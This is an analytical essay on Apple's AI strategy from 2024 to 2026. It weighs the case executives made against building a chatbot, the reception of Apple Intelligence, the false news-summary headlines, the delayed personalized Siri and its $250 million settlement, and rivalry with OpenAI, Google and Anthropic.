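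Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above many of its search results, are also evidence for Apple's case for integrated AI. In May 2025, 1.5 billion people a month saw them, according to Search Engine Land, while ChatGPT, Perplexity and Claude together were still "barely a blip" in search. But the figure counts people who saw an answer while searching, many of whom may not have wanted it, whereas people who open ChatGPT have chosen to use it.

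Chatbots grew to hundreds of millions of weekly users, which counts against the strong premise that people dislike going somewhere else to chat. A weaker premise is still consistent with this growth: people prefer help on the spot for small jobs but will go elsewhere for larger ones. That is a good reason for Apple to build Live Translation, but it doesn't justify avoiding a chatbot.

People had been asking Siri questions since 2011, whereas Apple had no general online store in the 1990s that customers were used to and found disappointing. This difference weakens any reply from Federighi that Apple needn't supply everything people enjoy, as with Amazon. Before he brought up Amazon, Stern had already told him that people expected Siri to be at least as good as the competition, and he agreed that "ultimately it should be".

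### Whether a chat takes people away from the task

The second premise is true of a separate app that can't see anything else on the phone. It is a weaker objection to a chatbot built into the operating system, such as Campos, because an assistant can be both conversational and integrated with the rest of the phone.

Sometimes a chatbot doesn't take people away from a task, because they haven't started one in another app. The host of the Saturday dinner who wonders what to cook for six people isn't in the middle of using an app, and can work out the menu in the conversation itself. The same goes for brainstorming and talking through a personal problem, the two uses that Federighi conceded. These uses were hard for his argument to address because neither has an obvious app where Apple could have added a button.

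Another drawback, Gruber complained, was that he could not go back to earlier exchanges with Siri, even helpful ones. Suppose the host settles the menu on Tuesday, and on Thursday a third guest turns out to be vegetarian. If the host can reopen the chat, one sentence is enough, because the earlier messages still contain the guest list, the nut allergy and the rejected dishes. Otherwise the host has to explain everything again and might forget the allergy. Copying the finished menu into Notes saves the dishes but not the reasons for choosing them.

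Translation and summary features work well without a place to return to because they have no conversation history to lose. A conversation that lasts several days does need such a place, so "no destination" is a poor rule for an assistant meant for long conversations, and Apple eventually added a Siri app.

### Personal data and ChatGPT

Apple's access to apps and personal data was, in principle, the strongest part of its case. An iPhone holds messages, emails and calendar entries that a chatbot without that access would have to ask about. In June 2025, however, Apple had not delivered the version of Siri that could use them, so this was an advantage it only hoped to have. Federighi told Stern that when it came to reliably automating what a device can do, "no one's doing it really well right now".

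Chatbots had also begun to gather personal information from their conversations with users. Spoonauer mentions a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that people used ChatGPT for life decisions because it had the full context of the people in their lives and what they had talked about. Altman had an interest in promoting his product, but people had told ChatGPT a great deal, and "don't know you at all" was less true than when Federighi said it in October 2024. The information still differed from what an iPhone held. For example, a user might have told ChatGPT about worries over a parent's health, while the iPhone had the arrival time of the parent's flight.

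The third premise is more awkward for Apple because it is a reason to build a chatbot. If access to personal data makes AI more useful, it would make a chatbot more useful too, and Apple was better placed than OpenAI to offer a chatbot with that access on the iPhone.

It is also hard to reconcile with the fourth premise. Under the 2024 arrangement, people who wanted a long, open-ended answer got it from ChatGPT, which could not search their messages. So the people most interested in conversation missed out on what Apple said made its AI special. Apple had good privacy reasons to keep this data from OpenAI, but they would not have applied in the same way to its own chatbot.

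Siri's hand-off to ChatGPT was also clumsy. *Thoughts on the WWDC 2024 keynote on Apple Intelligence* (Willison, 2024) describes a demonstration in which a user tells Siri about some salmon, lemons and tomatoes and asks for a five-course meal. Willison found Siri's request for permission to use ChatGPT "very prominent". Such requests protect the user's privacy, but they suit an occasional question better than a long exchange. Anyone who wanted a long exchange would probably open the ChatGPT app, a step Federighi wanted to spare people.

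Apple also had a reason besides quality for choosing ChatGPT. Cue testified that OpenAI and Google had competed in a "bake-off" and that Google lost because of unacceptable terms, according to Search Engine Land. Federighi and Cook may have sincerely thought ChatGPT was the best, but they did not mention the terms.

Even if the first four premises were true, they would show only that Apple could manage without a chatbot. Apple might still want one because customers would like it, or because it didn't want to depend on another company for something its customers used every day. Cue told the court, "You may not need an iPhone 10 years from now." An executive who takes that possibility seriously has reason to care who makes the assistant people talk to, whatever he thinks of chat as a format.

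### The public position and Apple's plans

These statements are good evidence of the position Apple wanted to present, but much weaker evidence of what it was planning. Federighi spoke of a chatbot "bolted on" to the side in October 2024 and again in June 2025, which suggests a prepared line, like Cook's repeated answers on the earnings calls. When Stern asked whether the effort under way was meant to make Siri a "more interactive AI companion", Federighi began with "Sure", then said he did not want to discuss future plans.

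Bloomberg's reporting from the weeks before the interviews points to more ambitious work. MacRumors' *Apple's Next-Gen Version of Siri Is 'On Par' With ChatGPT* (2025), published on May 19, said that some executives were pushing to compete with ChatGPT and that Apple was discussing whether to let Siri gather and combine information from across the web, as ChatGPT does. Two weeks later, MacRumors' *Apple's ChatGPT Rival Moves Forward, But Siri's Future Still Uncertain* (2025) reported that Apple was using models of four sizes internally. The largest had 150 billion parameters, fifty times as many as the model that ran on Apple's devices, and came close to recent versions of ChatGPT in Apple's own tests.

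Federighi may have been telling the truth. Some executives were pushing for a chatbot, but that did not yet make it Apple's main goal, and he qualified his statement with "primary" and "at this time". He may also have believed the argument. Former colleagues said Giannandrea expressed similar doubts about chatbots in private meetings, where he had no customers to persuade.

But the argument was also convenient. In June 2025 Apple had more than twenty AI features to promote, a late Siri and no chatbot, so its executives had good reason to say that features mattered more than chatbots, whether or not they believed it. Apple had been promoting personal context since June 2024, and Federighi had dismissed the "bolted on" chatbot in October 2024, so the company did not invent this position to excuse the postponement of March 2025. But even in October, Federighi was answering a question about why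 Apple's AI was late.

Federighi told Stern that Apple's newest server model was "GPT-4o class in many regards". GPT-4o was the OpenAI model behind the original ChatGPT hand-off. If that comparison was accurate, Apple had a model good enough for a basic chatbot and chose not to offer one. But "in many regards" allows for weaknesses in others, and Apple turned to Google for its next models within months.

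AppleInsider's writer agreed with the executives that Apple was in "a totally different race" and concluded from the interviews that it didn't seem likely to release an AI app or a chatbot. But if Apple was still using Veritas that September to gather opinions on the chat format, Federighi's "time will tell" probably described the company's position in June accurately.

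## The reception of Apple Intelligence and the delayed Siri

Apple's version of integrated AI had been available for eight months when Federighi and Joswiak argued for that approach in June 2025. Journalists often call its launch lukewarm. Nusca wrote in March 2025 that reviewers had found the features incremental and well short of what Apple's marketing had promised. Owners' opinions are harder to judge because surveys have produced conflicting results.

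### What owners thought of the features

SellCell, a website that compares offers for used phones, reported in its *iPhone vs. Samsung AI Survey* (2024) that 73% of iPhone users found little or no value in the AI features, a figure that has been widely quoted. The investment bank Morgan Stanley reported a much more positive result in a note to investors, which PYMNTS's *Morgan Stanley* summarizes. MacTrast's *50% of Survey Respondents Say They’re Willing to Pay at Least $10* gives the bank's sample size. The technology site CNET commissioned a third survey from the pollster YouGov, and Al-Heeti reported the results in *Smartphone Buyers Care Even Less About AI Than They Did Last Year*.

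| | SellCell | Morgan Stanley | CNET and YouGov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | November 28 to December 6, 2024 | February and March 2025 | May 13 to 15, 2025 |
| Sample | Over 1,000 US owners of iPhones that run Apple Intelligence, and as many Samsung owners | About 3,300 US consumers, 450 of them with such an iPhone | 2,201 US adults, 2,129 of them with a smartphone |
| Had used Apple Intelligence | 41.6% | 80% of those with a suitable iPhone | No figure |
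| Main result | 73% of users unimpressed | Net promoter score of 53 | 11% would upgrade for AI |

SellCell based the 73% on the iPhone owners who had used any of the features, a little over 400 people. It asked them whether the features "currently add significant value to your iPhone experience". 11.1% called them very valuable and 15.9% somewhat valuable. Another 64.7% chose the answer that the features were not very valuable and that other features were more important, and 8.3% said they added little to no value. In its headline, SellCell combined the last two groups and described both as finding little to no value. Someone who liked the email summaries but cared more about the camera could easily have been counted in the 73%.

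The survey also came before iOS 18.2 added the hand-off to ChatGPT, and only 3.1% of the users had tried the improved Siri. It is therefore very weak evidence of what people thought of Siri.

SellCell screened out people without a suitable phone, but it did not report how it found the others or whether it weighted their answers to match the population. Even a random sample of 400 would have a margin of error of about four points. People who volunteer for a survey may differ from other owners by much more than that, and a larger sample wouldn't fix it. Such a sample is more useful for comparing groups within it, and Apple's users were less disappointed than Samsung's. When SellCell asked Samsung owners the same question about Samsung's AI, 87% gave one of the two lowest answers, and 51.9% chose the very lowest.

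Morgan Stanley's net promoter score comes from asking people how likely they are, from 0 to 10, to recommend a product. The percentage who answer 6 or less is subtracted from the percentage who answer 9 or 10, so a score of 53 means that at least 53% answered 9 or 10. In SellCell's survey, only 27% of users found the features even somewhat valuable. If both results described the same people, at least a quarter of them would have been keen to recommend something they didn't find valuable. The surveys must have reached different kinds of users, or opinions improved considerably over the winter.

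The gap in usage is easier to explain. In SellCell's survey, 57.6% of the owners who had not used the features, or about a third of the whole sample, said they had not installed the latest software. If those owners had all updated and tried a feature by March, usage would have risen to about 75%, close to Morgan Stanley's 80%.

Wording seems to have mattered most in questions about money. SellCell asked users whether they would pay for a subscription to AI services, and 86.5% said no. Morgan Stanley asked people for the most they would pay each month for unlimited Apple Intelligence, and a little over half named at least $10. Asking people for a price encourages them to name one. EMARKETER's *Interest in on-device AI continues to decline, consumers aren’t willing to pay* reports that just 3% of smartphone owners in CNET's survey were willing to pay extra for AI.

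Morgan Stanley also had a stake in the answer. MacDailyNews' *Morgan Stanley* (2025) reported that the bank rated Apple's shares "Overweight", a recommendation to investors that strong demand for Apple Intelligence would support. The bank still conceded in its note that much of the public criticism was warranted.

CNET's survey has the best design of the three, because YouGov weighted the answers to represent all US adults. But it covers every brand of phone, including many models that could not run Apple Intelligence. Asked what would make them upgrade, 62% of smartphone owners chose price, 54% battery life and 11% AI, down from 18% for AI in a similar survey the year before. About three in ten didn't find AI on their phones helpful and didn't want more of it, while 14% found it helpful and looked forward to more. YouGov asked about upgrades again in spring 2026, and 12% of 2,407 smartphone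 owners chose AI, according to MacRumors' *Few Smartphone Owners Care About Foldables or AI, Survey Suggests* (2026).

"Lukewarm" thus fairly describes how much Americans cared about AI when choosing a phone, but it is less clear that it describes how owners felt about Apple's features after using them. Some professional testers liked the features. The British consumer organization Which? ranked the iPhone 16 Pro Max ahead of phones from Samsung and Google for its writing tools and summaries, and called its notification summaries "a clear plus".

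### The false headlines

Those notification summaries gave Apple its worst publicity of the launch. In December 2024, the week Apple Intelligence launched in the UK, an iPhone's summary of BBC News alerts included the false claim that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. Police had arrested Mangione over the killing of the health insurance executive Brian Thompson. The BBC complained to Apple about the summary.

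The feature uses a language model to shorten an app's alerts to a line or two. Willison (2024) understood this to be a small model, with about 3 billion parameters, that ran on the phone itself. He also noted that it had reduced a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested", although no arrest had taken place.

The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders called on Apple to remove the feature, according to Cult of Mac's *Apple faces pressure to drop AI news summaries after false headline*. A later summary named Luke Littler the winner of the world darts championship before he had played the final, and another falsely stated that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. The BBC again demanded an urgent fix, "as this has happened multiple times", according to MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More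 Fake News Headlines* (2025).

More false summaries followed, including claims that Luke Littler had won the final of the world darts championship, which he had not yet played, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines* (2025) reported that the BBC again demanded an urgent fix, "as this has happened multiple times". Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story* reported that Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in mid-January 2025 and said they would return after improvements. Summaries for other apps stayed on.

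Apple switched the news summaries back on that summer in a test version of iOS 26, according to heise online's *AI summaries reactivated*. The research group AI Forensics later had Apple's model summarize 900 texts about ambiguous social situations for *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026). In 15% of cases, the summary added a connection that was not in the text, and 72% of those additions followed a stereotype. A Google model with a third as many parameters made such errors in only 6% of the same situations, according to The Decoder, so the small size of Apple's model doesn't by itself explain its errors. The researchers deliberately made the texts ambiguous, however, and such errors would probably be much less common in summaries of ordinary messages.

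Nobody outside Apple knows how often the news summaries failed, and Apple did not disclose how many reports it had received. The error rate may have been very low, since a few false headlines are a small share of the alerts on millions of phones. But each error appeared under the logo of a news organization that had not written it. The mistakes also weaken the argument that integrated AI lets users easily check a summary against the original, because a false headline looks complete and gives many people no reason to open the article.

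### The promise of a personalized Siri

Apple also advertised the personalized Siri before it was finished. It had presented the feature at WWDC in June 2024, and Federighi later told Ulanoff that the company had expected to release it by December, or by spring 2025 at the latest. Apple promoted it in advertisements and videos for the iPhone 16, which went on sale in September 2024. MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026) recounts that the advertisements had run for months before Apple postponed the feature in March 2025 and withdrew them.

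Within two weeks, on March 19, buyers sued Apple in federal court in San Jose for false advertising and unfair competition, according to Axios' *Apple sued for false advertising over Apple Intelligence* (2025). They argued that Apple had promoted abilities that "did not exist at the time, do not exist now". The US advertising industry's watchdog, the National Advertising Division, also concluded that Apple had falsely suggested the new Siri was "available now", CTV News reported. On March 20, the day after the lawsuit, Apple told its staff that Rockwell would take over Siri.

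Apple agreed to pay $250 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the parties filed the settlement in May 2026. It covers about 36 million devices, according to The Next Web: every iPhone 16 model, iPhone 15 Pro and iPhone 15 Pro Max bought in the US between June 10, 2024 and March 29, 2025. A judge approved the settlement in July (Miller, 2026, *Apple Siri settlement*), and claims opened in September (Viviani, 2026, *iPhone owners included in Apple’s $250 million settlement can begin filing claims*). Buyers have until December 21 to claim $25 per device, which could rise to $95 if few people claim (Levine, 2026, *Apple Intelligence Settlement*).

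Even before lawyers' fees, the fund could pay $25 on only 10 million devices, well under a third of those eligible. In *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (2026), the blogger Michael Tsai wrote that $25 "doesn't seem like much consolation" for someone who had bought an $800 phone for features that never shipped. But he couldn't think of a better remedy, since most buyers would no longer have their old phone to go back to.

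The plaintiffs' claim and Federighi's account can both be true. He said that Apple had a working version of the personalized Siri in June 2024 and was highly confident in it, but customers who bought the phone after seeing the advertisement could not use that version.

### The update planned for iOS 26.4

After the delay, Apple stopped giving precise release dates for the new Siri. Federighi told Ulanoff that the company would not announce a date until the new version worked well enough to release. Apple did confirm that it planned to release it in 2026, and in October 2025 Cook said it was on schedule for that year, according to AppleInsider.

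In January 2026, Gurman expected the personalized features to arrive within weeks, in iOS 26.4, with Siri's appearance unchanged. By February 13, Tsai was writing about another delay. On April 1, people were still waiting, and Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27’s new Siri is coming*, expected Apple to present the promised features at WWDC. Apple presented them on June 8. Fortune (2026) described Siri AI as fulfilling the promise of improvements that Apple had first made in 2024.

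Apple never released the intermediate Siri, which would have been able to find a flight in customers' messages and act in their apps, but without a chat interface. The iOS 26.4 date came from Bloomberg's sources, so the delay broke no public promise, but it removed the best test of what customers wanted. They would have had this Siri for about six months before the chatbot arrived. If they had been happy with it, better features might have been enough without a chatbot. Instead, Apple released the personal features and the chatbot together.

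### Two accounts of the delay

Federighi gave Ulanoff the fullest technical explanation in June 2025. The personalized Siri had to search an index of the owner's messages, emails and other content by meaning. It then had to carry out the request through app intents, which apps use to describe to the system the actions they can perform. For example, if a user asked for the podcast that Joswiak had sent, Siri would have to find it in their texts or emails and might then have to play it.

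Apple designed two architectures for the delayed Siri. The first, V1, appeared in the videos at WWDC 2024. Apple spent months extending it to more apps and improving its search, but Federighi said its limitations kept it below the quality that customers expected. In spring 2025 Apple decided to move to V2, a "deeper end-to-end architecture" it had been developing alongside V1. Federighi told Ulanoff that this did not mean rebuilding Siri entirely. He described V1 as "sort of half of the V2 architecture" and said Apple was now extending it across the whole of Siri.

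He did not say what the other half had been. Presumably the old command system continued to handle some requests while the new technology handled others. If so, a request such as "Text everyone coming on Saturday and ask about allergies" could fail when one system had to pass it to the other, even if each worked on its own. An end-to-end system would handle the entire request, from finding the guests to sending the texts.

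A year later Rockwell gave a different account. He said the incremental version of Siri that his team had working in 2025 added tool calling. Tool calling lets a language model choose an action that a program offers, such as sending a message, and supply the details the action needs. In remarks quoted by 9to5Mac, he said the team didn't feel this version delivered the experience they wanted, so they rebuilt Siri "from the ground up" on Apple's newest models.

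Both men said that Apple had a first version working, judged it not good enough, and chose a deeper redesign over an earlier release. Neither attributed the delay to privacy, which had been Ulanoff's guess, or to a shortage of computing power. Neither said that Apple had delayed the features to build a chatbot.

Federighi and Rockwell disagree about how much of the old work survived. Federighi said in 2025 that V2 was not a fresh start, while Rockwell said in 2026 that his team had started again from the ground up. They may have been describing the same change, if Federighi wanted to reassure customers that the work was not lost and Rockwell wanted to present a new product. But Rockwell may have meant a later change. His description of an incremental Siri with tool calling closely fits the version that Gurman expected in iOS 26.4, and the rebuilt Siri's models draw on Google's Gemini, for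 which Apple finalized a contract only in November 2025. If Rockwell did mean a later change, Apple gave up on a personalized Siri twice, once in spring 2025 and again before iOS 26.4 came out. This reading explains the dates better, though neither executive has confirmed it.

Both accounts also flatter Apple by presenting a missed deadline as a decision to protect quality. TechRadar's *‘We tore it to the ground’* (2026) objected that a company with Apple's talent and experience should have known from the start what a real AI assistant would require, especially with rival models to learn from. The former employees who blamed the failure on indecision and poor leadership were less flattering, but their account is compatible with Federighi's, since a badly led team may well choose an architecture that can't reach the quality it needs.

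### iPhone sales

There is little public evidence that weak AI features reduced Apple's sales, though such a loss could have pushed the company toward a chatbot. Nusca wrote that device sales "atypically slipped" in the quarter when the iPhone 16 went on sale without its AI features, and he linked the slip to those features, but he gave no figure. Prices, competition in China and how recently people bought their last phone also affect quarterly sales.

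The lawsuit doesn't resolve the question either. According to Quartz (2026), the plaintiffs argued that buyers would have paid less for the phone or not bought it if they had known about the missing features. Apple settled before a trial could test this claim. Spread over 36 million devices, the $250 million settlement comes to about $7 each, but companies settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, so this figure doesn't measure what the missing Siri features were worth to buyers.

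Demand for the next iPhone is some evidence against a large effect. The phone came out in September 2025, when the personalized Siri was still missing and Apple had admitted the delay. Morgan Stanley's analysts found demand for it "modestly stronger than we originally expected", according to MacRumors' *Morgan Stanley Articles*. They judged this from delivery times and suppliers, which indicate sales only roughly. Longport's *Morgan Stanley gives Apple an "Overweight" rating* reported that 37% of iPhone owners in the bank's survey at the end of 2025 planned to upgrade, two percentage points more than a year before, even though people had become less aware of Apple Intelligence and less willing to pay for it. Upgrade plans reached a record in China, where Apple Intelligence was not available.

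This doesn't prove that the AI features made no difference, since demand might have been even stronger with a good Siri. A convincing test would compare sales of the same iPhone in similar countries before and after Apple Intelligence arrived there. Apple has the figures but has not published such a comparison. The public evidence can still rule out a collapse in demand that forced Apple to act.

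It is more plausible that Apple feared losing customers later. In SellCell's survey, 16.8% of Apple Intelligence users said they would consider switching to Samsung for significantly better AI, while 78.9% said they would stay with the iPhone regardless. People often say they would switch and then don't, but an executive planning for the next five years could reasonably worry about one user in six.

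Investors were worried too. Liedtke (2025) reported in *Apple admits it's not ready to roll out Siri AI* that Apple's shares had fallen 20% in 2025 by the time of WWDC that June. He listed several threats to the company besides AI, including tariffs and the possible loss of $20 billion a year from Google, so the fall can't be attributed to disappointment with Siri alone.

### Whether Apple needed a chatbot or better features

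Most documented complaints were requests for better features. Publishers wanted Apple to stop putting false headlines under their names, and the plaintiffs wanted the advertised Siri, which was supposed to find a flight and use apps. A chatbot would not have satisfied either group, and it could also have given false answers. The public results of the three surveys include no question about whether people wanted Apple to make a chatbot.

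Some people seemed interested in something more conversational. Dipanjan Chatterjee, an analyst at Forrester Research, told Liedtke that text corrections and "cute emojis" could not make up for the lack of "an intuitive, interactive AI experience". That is closer to a request for a chatbot, though the personalized Siri might also have met it. Federighi said that when the Siri features failed to appear, people asked what had happened to Apple's chatbot. Apple had never promised one, so at least some of the disappointment came from comparing Siri with ChatGPT.

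A chatbot might solve a problem suggested by CNET's survey. One smartphone owner in five did not know how to use their phone's AI features, and only 13% used them to summarize or write text. Integrated AI was supposed to save people from thinking up a question, but they still had to find the right button in the right app. With a single place to type or speak, they could describe what they wanted and let the system choose the feature. Many people already knew where to find Siri, since 61% of iPhone owners in the same survey used it, though only a tenth of those did so every day.

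Fixing Siri could also have led Apple to a chatbot, even without demand for one. To find the right message and act on it reliably, an assistant must understand loosely worded requests, ask about what is unclear and remember the answer. Once Apple had models that could do this, it had most of what a chatbot needs, and adding a conversation window was a much smaller step. Apple's executives still described the result as an improved assistant. In June 2026, Federighi called it "integral but conversational" and denied that it was a separate chatbot, according to Tom's Guide (2026).

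## OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as competitors and suppliers

iPhone owners did not have to wait for Apple to get a chatbot. OpenAI released a ChatGPT app for the iPhone in May 2023, and Google and Anthropic followed with apps of their own. The three companies also sell AI models to other businesses, and in 2025 Apple considered each of them as a supplier for Siri.

### How many people used rival chatbots

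The case that Apple was falling behind rests largely on figures that OpenAI and Google published about themselves.

| | OpenAI, weekly users | Gemini app, monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Over 800 million | 650 million |
| July 2026 | Nearly 1 billion | 950 million |
| Autumn 2026 | 1.2 billion | Over 1 billion |

OpenAI (2025) gave the first ChatGPT figure at its developer conference in October 2025. ChatGPT had grown very quickly since the end of March, when it had 500 million weekly users, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion*. The Gemini figures come from Google and its parent company, Alphabet. EconoTimes' *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users* (2026) dates that milestone to August 11, 2026, and Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, covers the results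 that Alphabet published in October.

OpenAI's latest count of weekly users may include people who use products other than ChatGPT. Its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users" without naming a product. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February, according to CTV News, and was still just short of a billion on July 28, when The Information reported that it was seven months behind the company's target. Either ChatGPT added 200 million users in the next two months, after adding fewer than 100 million in the previous five, or OpenAI had started to count users of its other products.

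Weekly and monthly user counts aren't directly comparable, because a monthly count includes more occasional users. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot every day and another 100 use it once a month. The monthly count is 200, but the weekly count is about 123, because only about 23 of the occasional users open the chatbot in a typical week. A company with many occasional users therefore looks much bigger if it reports monthly counts.

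ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025 also count as monthly users, so it had at least that many monthly users, compared with Gemini's 650 million. Its actual lead was probably much larger. In early 2026 OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT had six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app. OpenAI chose that measure, and it may miss some use of Gemini on Android phones, where people can open the app with a button.

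Neither company reported how many of its users had an iPhone, or how many people used both chatbots.

### Phones with built-in chatbots

Google made Gemini the default assistant on its Pixel 9 phones in August 2024. ChannelNews' *Apple Eyes New AI Deal In Effort To Boost Siri* lists Samsung as another user of Google's model. From early 2025, owners of Samsung's Galaxy S25 could open Gemini with the side button. In China, Huawei, Honor and Oppo added a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to their assistants at about the same time.

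Such phones threaten Apple more directly than the ChatGPT app does, because people can use the app on an iPhone and remain Apple's customers. But anyone who wants a chatbot that opens with the side button and works across the phone's apps may have to buy another phone, because Apple largely reserves that kind of access for Siri. This would be a good reason to build a chatbot into the operating system, as Apple did, rather than release it as a separate app.

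But there is little sign that many people switched. In the surveys of 2024 and 2025, few phone owners said they would upgrade for AI. At the end of 2025, Morgan Stanley found record plans to upgrade to a new iPhone in China, even though Apple should have suffered most there, since several local rivals offered chatbots and Apple Intelligence was not available. Apple's executives may have expected the built-in chatbots to matter more once they improved, but sales figures could not yet confirm this.

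### OpenAI's devices and its hiring from Apple

In May 2025, about three weeks before Federighi said a chatbot had never been Apple's goal, OpenAI announced that it would buy the hardware start-up io Products for $6.5 billion. Jony Ive, Apple's former chief designer, had founded io with colleagues including Tang Tan, who had led product design for the iPhone and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Altman wants to develop a family of products that can replace today's smartphones and computers, according to *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

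OpenAI's first device is unlikely to replace a phone. In July 2026 Bloomberg's sources described a smart speaker without a screen that would use ChatGPT to answer questions, respond to messages and control household appliances. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) cites a report in The Information that the speaker would come out in early 2027. Apple also sells a speaker, the HomePod, but earns far more from the iPhone.

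OpenAI also hired heavily from Apple. It hired "virtually none" of Apple's employees in 2023 and about ten in 2024, according to The Information, cited in heise's *Glasses, smart speakers, and more*. The Decoder, citing the same outlet, reported more than two dozen hires in 2025 by the time of its article. By July 2026, Apple counted more than 400 of its former workers at OpenAI. That total may include people who had left Apple years earlier and worked elsewhere in between, so it isn't directly comparable with the yearly hiring figures.

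Apple gave the figure of 400 in a lawsuit filed on July 10, 2026 against OpenAI, Tan and Chang Liu, a former iPhone engineer. Apple claims that Liu downloaded dozens of confidential hardware files while working for OpenAI, and that Tan encouraged job applicants to share information about unreleased products (Gurman, *Apple Suing OpenAI, Two Former Employees for Trade Secrets Theft*, 2026). OpenAI denies the allegations. The Stanford law professor Mark Lemley pointed out in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring hundreds of a competitor's employees is legal in California. Using documents those employees had taken would be illegal.

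In October OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed information and to have forensic copies made of 14 employees' devices, according to *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026). Judge Edward Davila said at a hearing on October 14 that he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction. Hours earlier, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026), OpenAI had accused a former employee who returned to Apple of sending more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts and presenting OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple said it had found no evidence for this. Two weeks later the judge ordered OpenAI to disclose more about how it recruits, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

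The lawsuit is good evidence that Apple regarded OpenAI as a serious hardware competitor by the summer of 2026, but much weaker evidence about Siri. Apple sued half a year after Bloomberg revealed Campos, and the accusations concern product designs, components and manufacturing. The employees OpenAI recruited from Apple in 2025 worked mostly on hardware and interface design, so their departure does not explain why Siri needed a chat interface.

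OpenAI's plans could still have influenced Apple in two ways. People who talk to ChatGPT every day on an iPhone might later buy a device built around it, and a good conversational Siri would give them less reason to. Gurman reports that Apple is also working on smart glasses, pendants and AirPods with cameras. A pendant has no screen of apps to tap, so its assistant has to understand whatever the wearer says. The integrated AI that Federighi praised in 2025, which puts a button in the right app, wouldn't be much use there.

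### Income from search

Google pays Apple about $20 billion a year under an agreement to share revenue from searches in Safari. Apple earns nothing under that agreement when someone types a question into the ChatGPT app. Eddy Cue testified in May 2025 about the fall in Safari searches. He also said of the possible loss of Google's payments, "I've lost sleep thinking about it," according to Courthouse News' *Apple exec testifies AI may replace iPhones in 10 years* (2025).

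Cue's testimony is the best direct evidence that competition from chatbots worried a senior Apple executive, because he gave it under oath. It served Apple's interests in the case, but Gruber, on Daring Fireball, thought Cue was telling the truth. Google replied that it saw "an increase in total queries coming from Apple's devices and platforms", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Back On 'AI Hurting Search' Testimony*.

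On September 2, 2025, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google could keep paying Apple to be Safari's default search engine. He prohibited exclusive contracts for Google's search engine and its Gemini app, and in December he limited default agreements to one year at a time. Apple probably committed to a chatbot between late September 2025 and January 2026, when the legal threat to this income had mostly passed. Apple could still lose income if people searched less, because Google would have less revenue to share.

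Google's later results suggest that this danger was smaller than Cue feared, at least in the short run. Its revenue from search and related services rose 12% in the third quarter of 2026, and search queries grew faster than at any time in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Those figures cover all devices, so the results in Safari could have been worse. Apple's executives also had to decide in 2025, before the figures were available.

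A chatbot was also an odd way to protect this income. If Siri answers a question itself, the user doesn't need to search for it in Safari, and Apple earns no share of Google's advertising revenue. Apple might lose search income faster with a good Siri than with a bad one. The threat to search gives Apple a reason to control where people ask questions, since it could charge for that position or sell subscriptions later, but it would have to accept some loss of search income first.

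Cue testified that Apple had discussed adding AI search to Safari with OpenAI, Perplexity and Anthropic, according to TechSpot. Apple could have taken a share of their revenue, as it did of Google's, which would have been cheaper than building its own service. He told the court that the services were "just not good enough" yet, but that was as much a reason to wait for them to improve as to build one.

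### Anthropic as a rival

There is little reason to think that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, threatened the iPhone. When Cue explained the fall in Safari searches, he gave ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Microsoft's AI as examples of what people were using instead, Courthouse News reported. Anthropic came up only as a possible supplier for Safari. Cue was only giving examples, but he would probably have mentioned Claude if Apple had seen it as a main cause of the fall.

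OpenAI also claimed in early 2026 that people spent four times as long in ChatGPT as in all other AI apps combined. If that is even roughly right, Claude had only a small share of the time people spent with chatbots. The claim comes from a competitor, and it may leave out people who use Claude for programming or through their employer's software. Those uses matter a great deal to Anthropic's business but hardly affect which phone someone buys.

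Apple was one of the businesses that used Claude. "Apple runs on Anthropic at this point," Gurman said on the technology podcast TBPN, as quoted in 9to5Mac's *New interview highlights Apple's dependence on Anthropic for product development*. He said Apple ran custom versions of Claude on its own servers for product development and many internal tools. Apple risked coming to depend on Anthropic's models and having to pay whatever Anthropic asked.

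### How Apple chose a model supplier

On June 30, 2025, Bloomberg reported that Apple was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about using their models in Siri instead of its own. Apple had asked both companies to train versions that could run on its Private Cloud Compute servers, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple might ditch internal AI efforts for Siri revamp* (2025). Users' requests would therefore stay on Apple's servers. By July, Apple was also evaluating Google's models.

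The talks with Anthropic reportedly failed over money. According to MacTrast's *Apple Almost Chose 'Claude' to Power the New Siri* (2026), Gurman said Apple had planned to "rebuild Siri around Claude", but Anthropic wanted "several billion dollars a year", with the price doubling annually for three years. At a starting price of $2 billion, Apple would have paid $14 billion over three years. Gurman is the only source for these terms, and his account sounds like Apple's side of the story.

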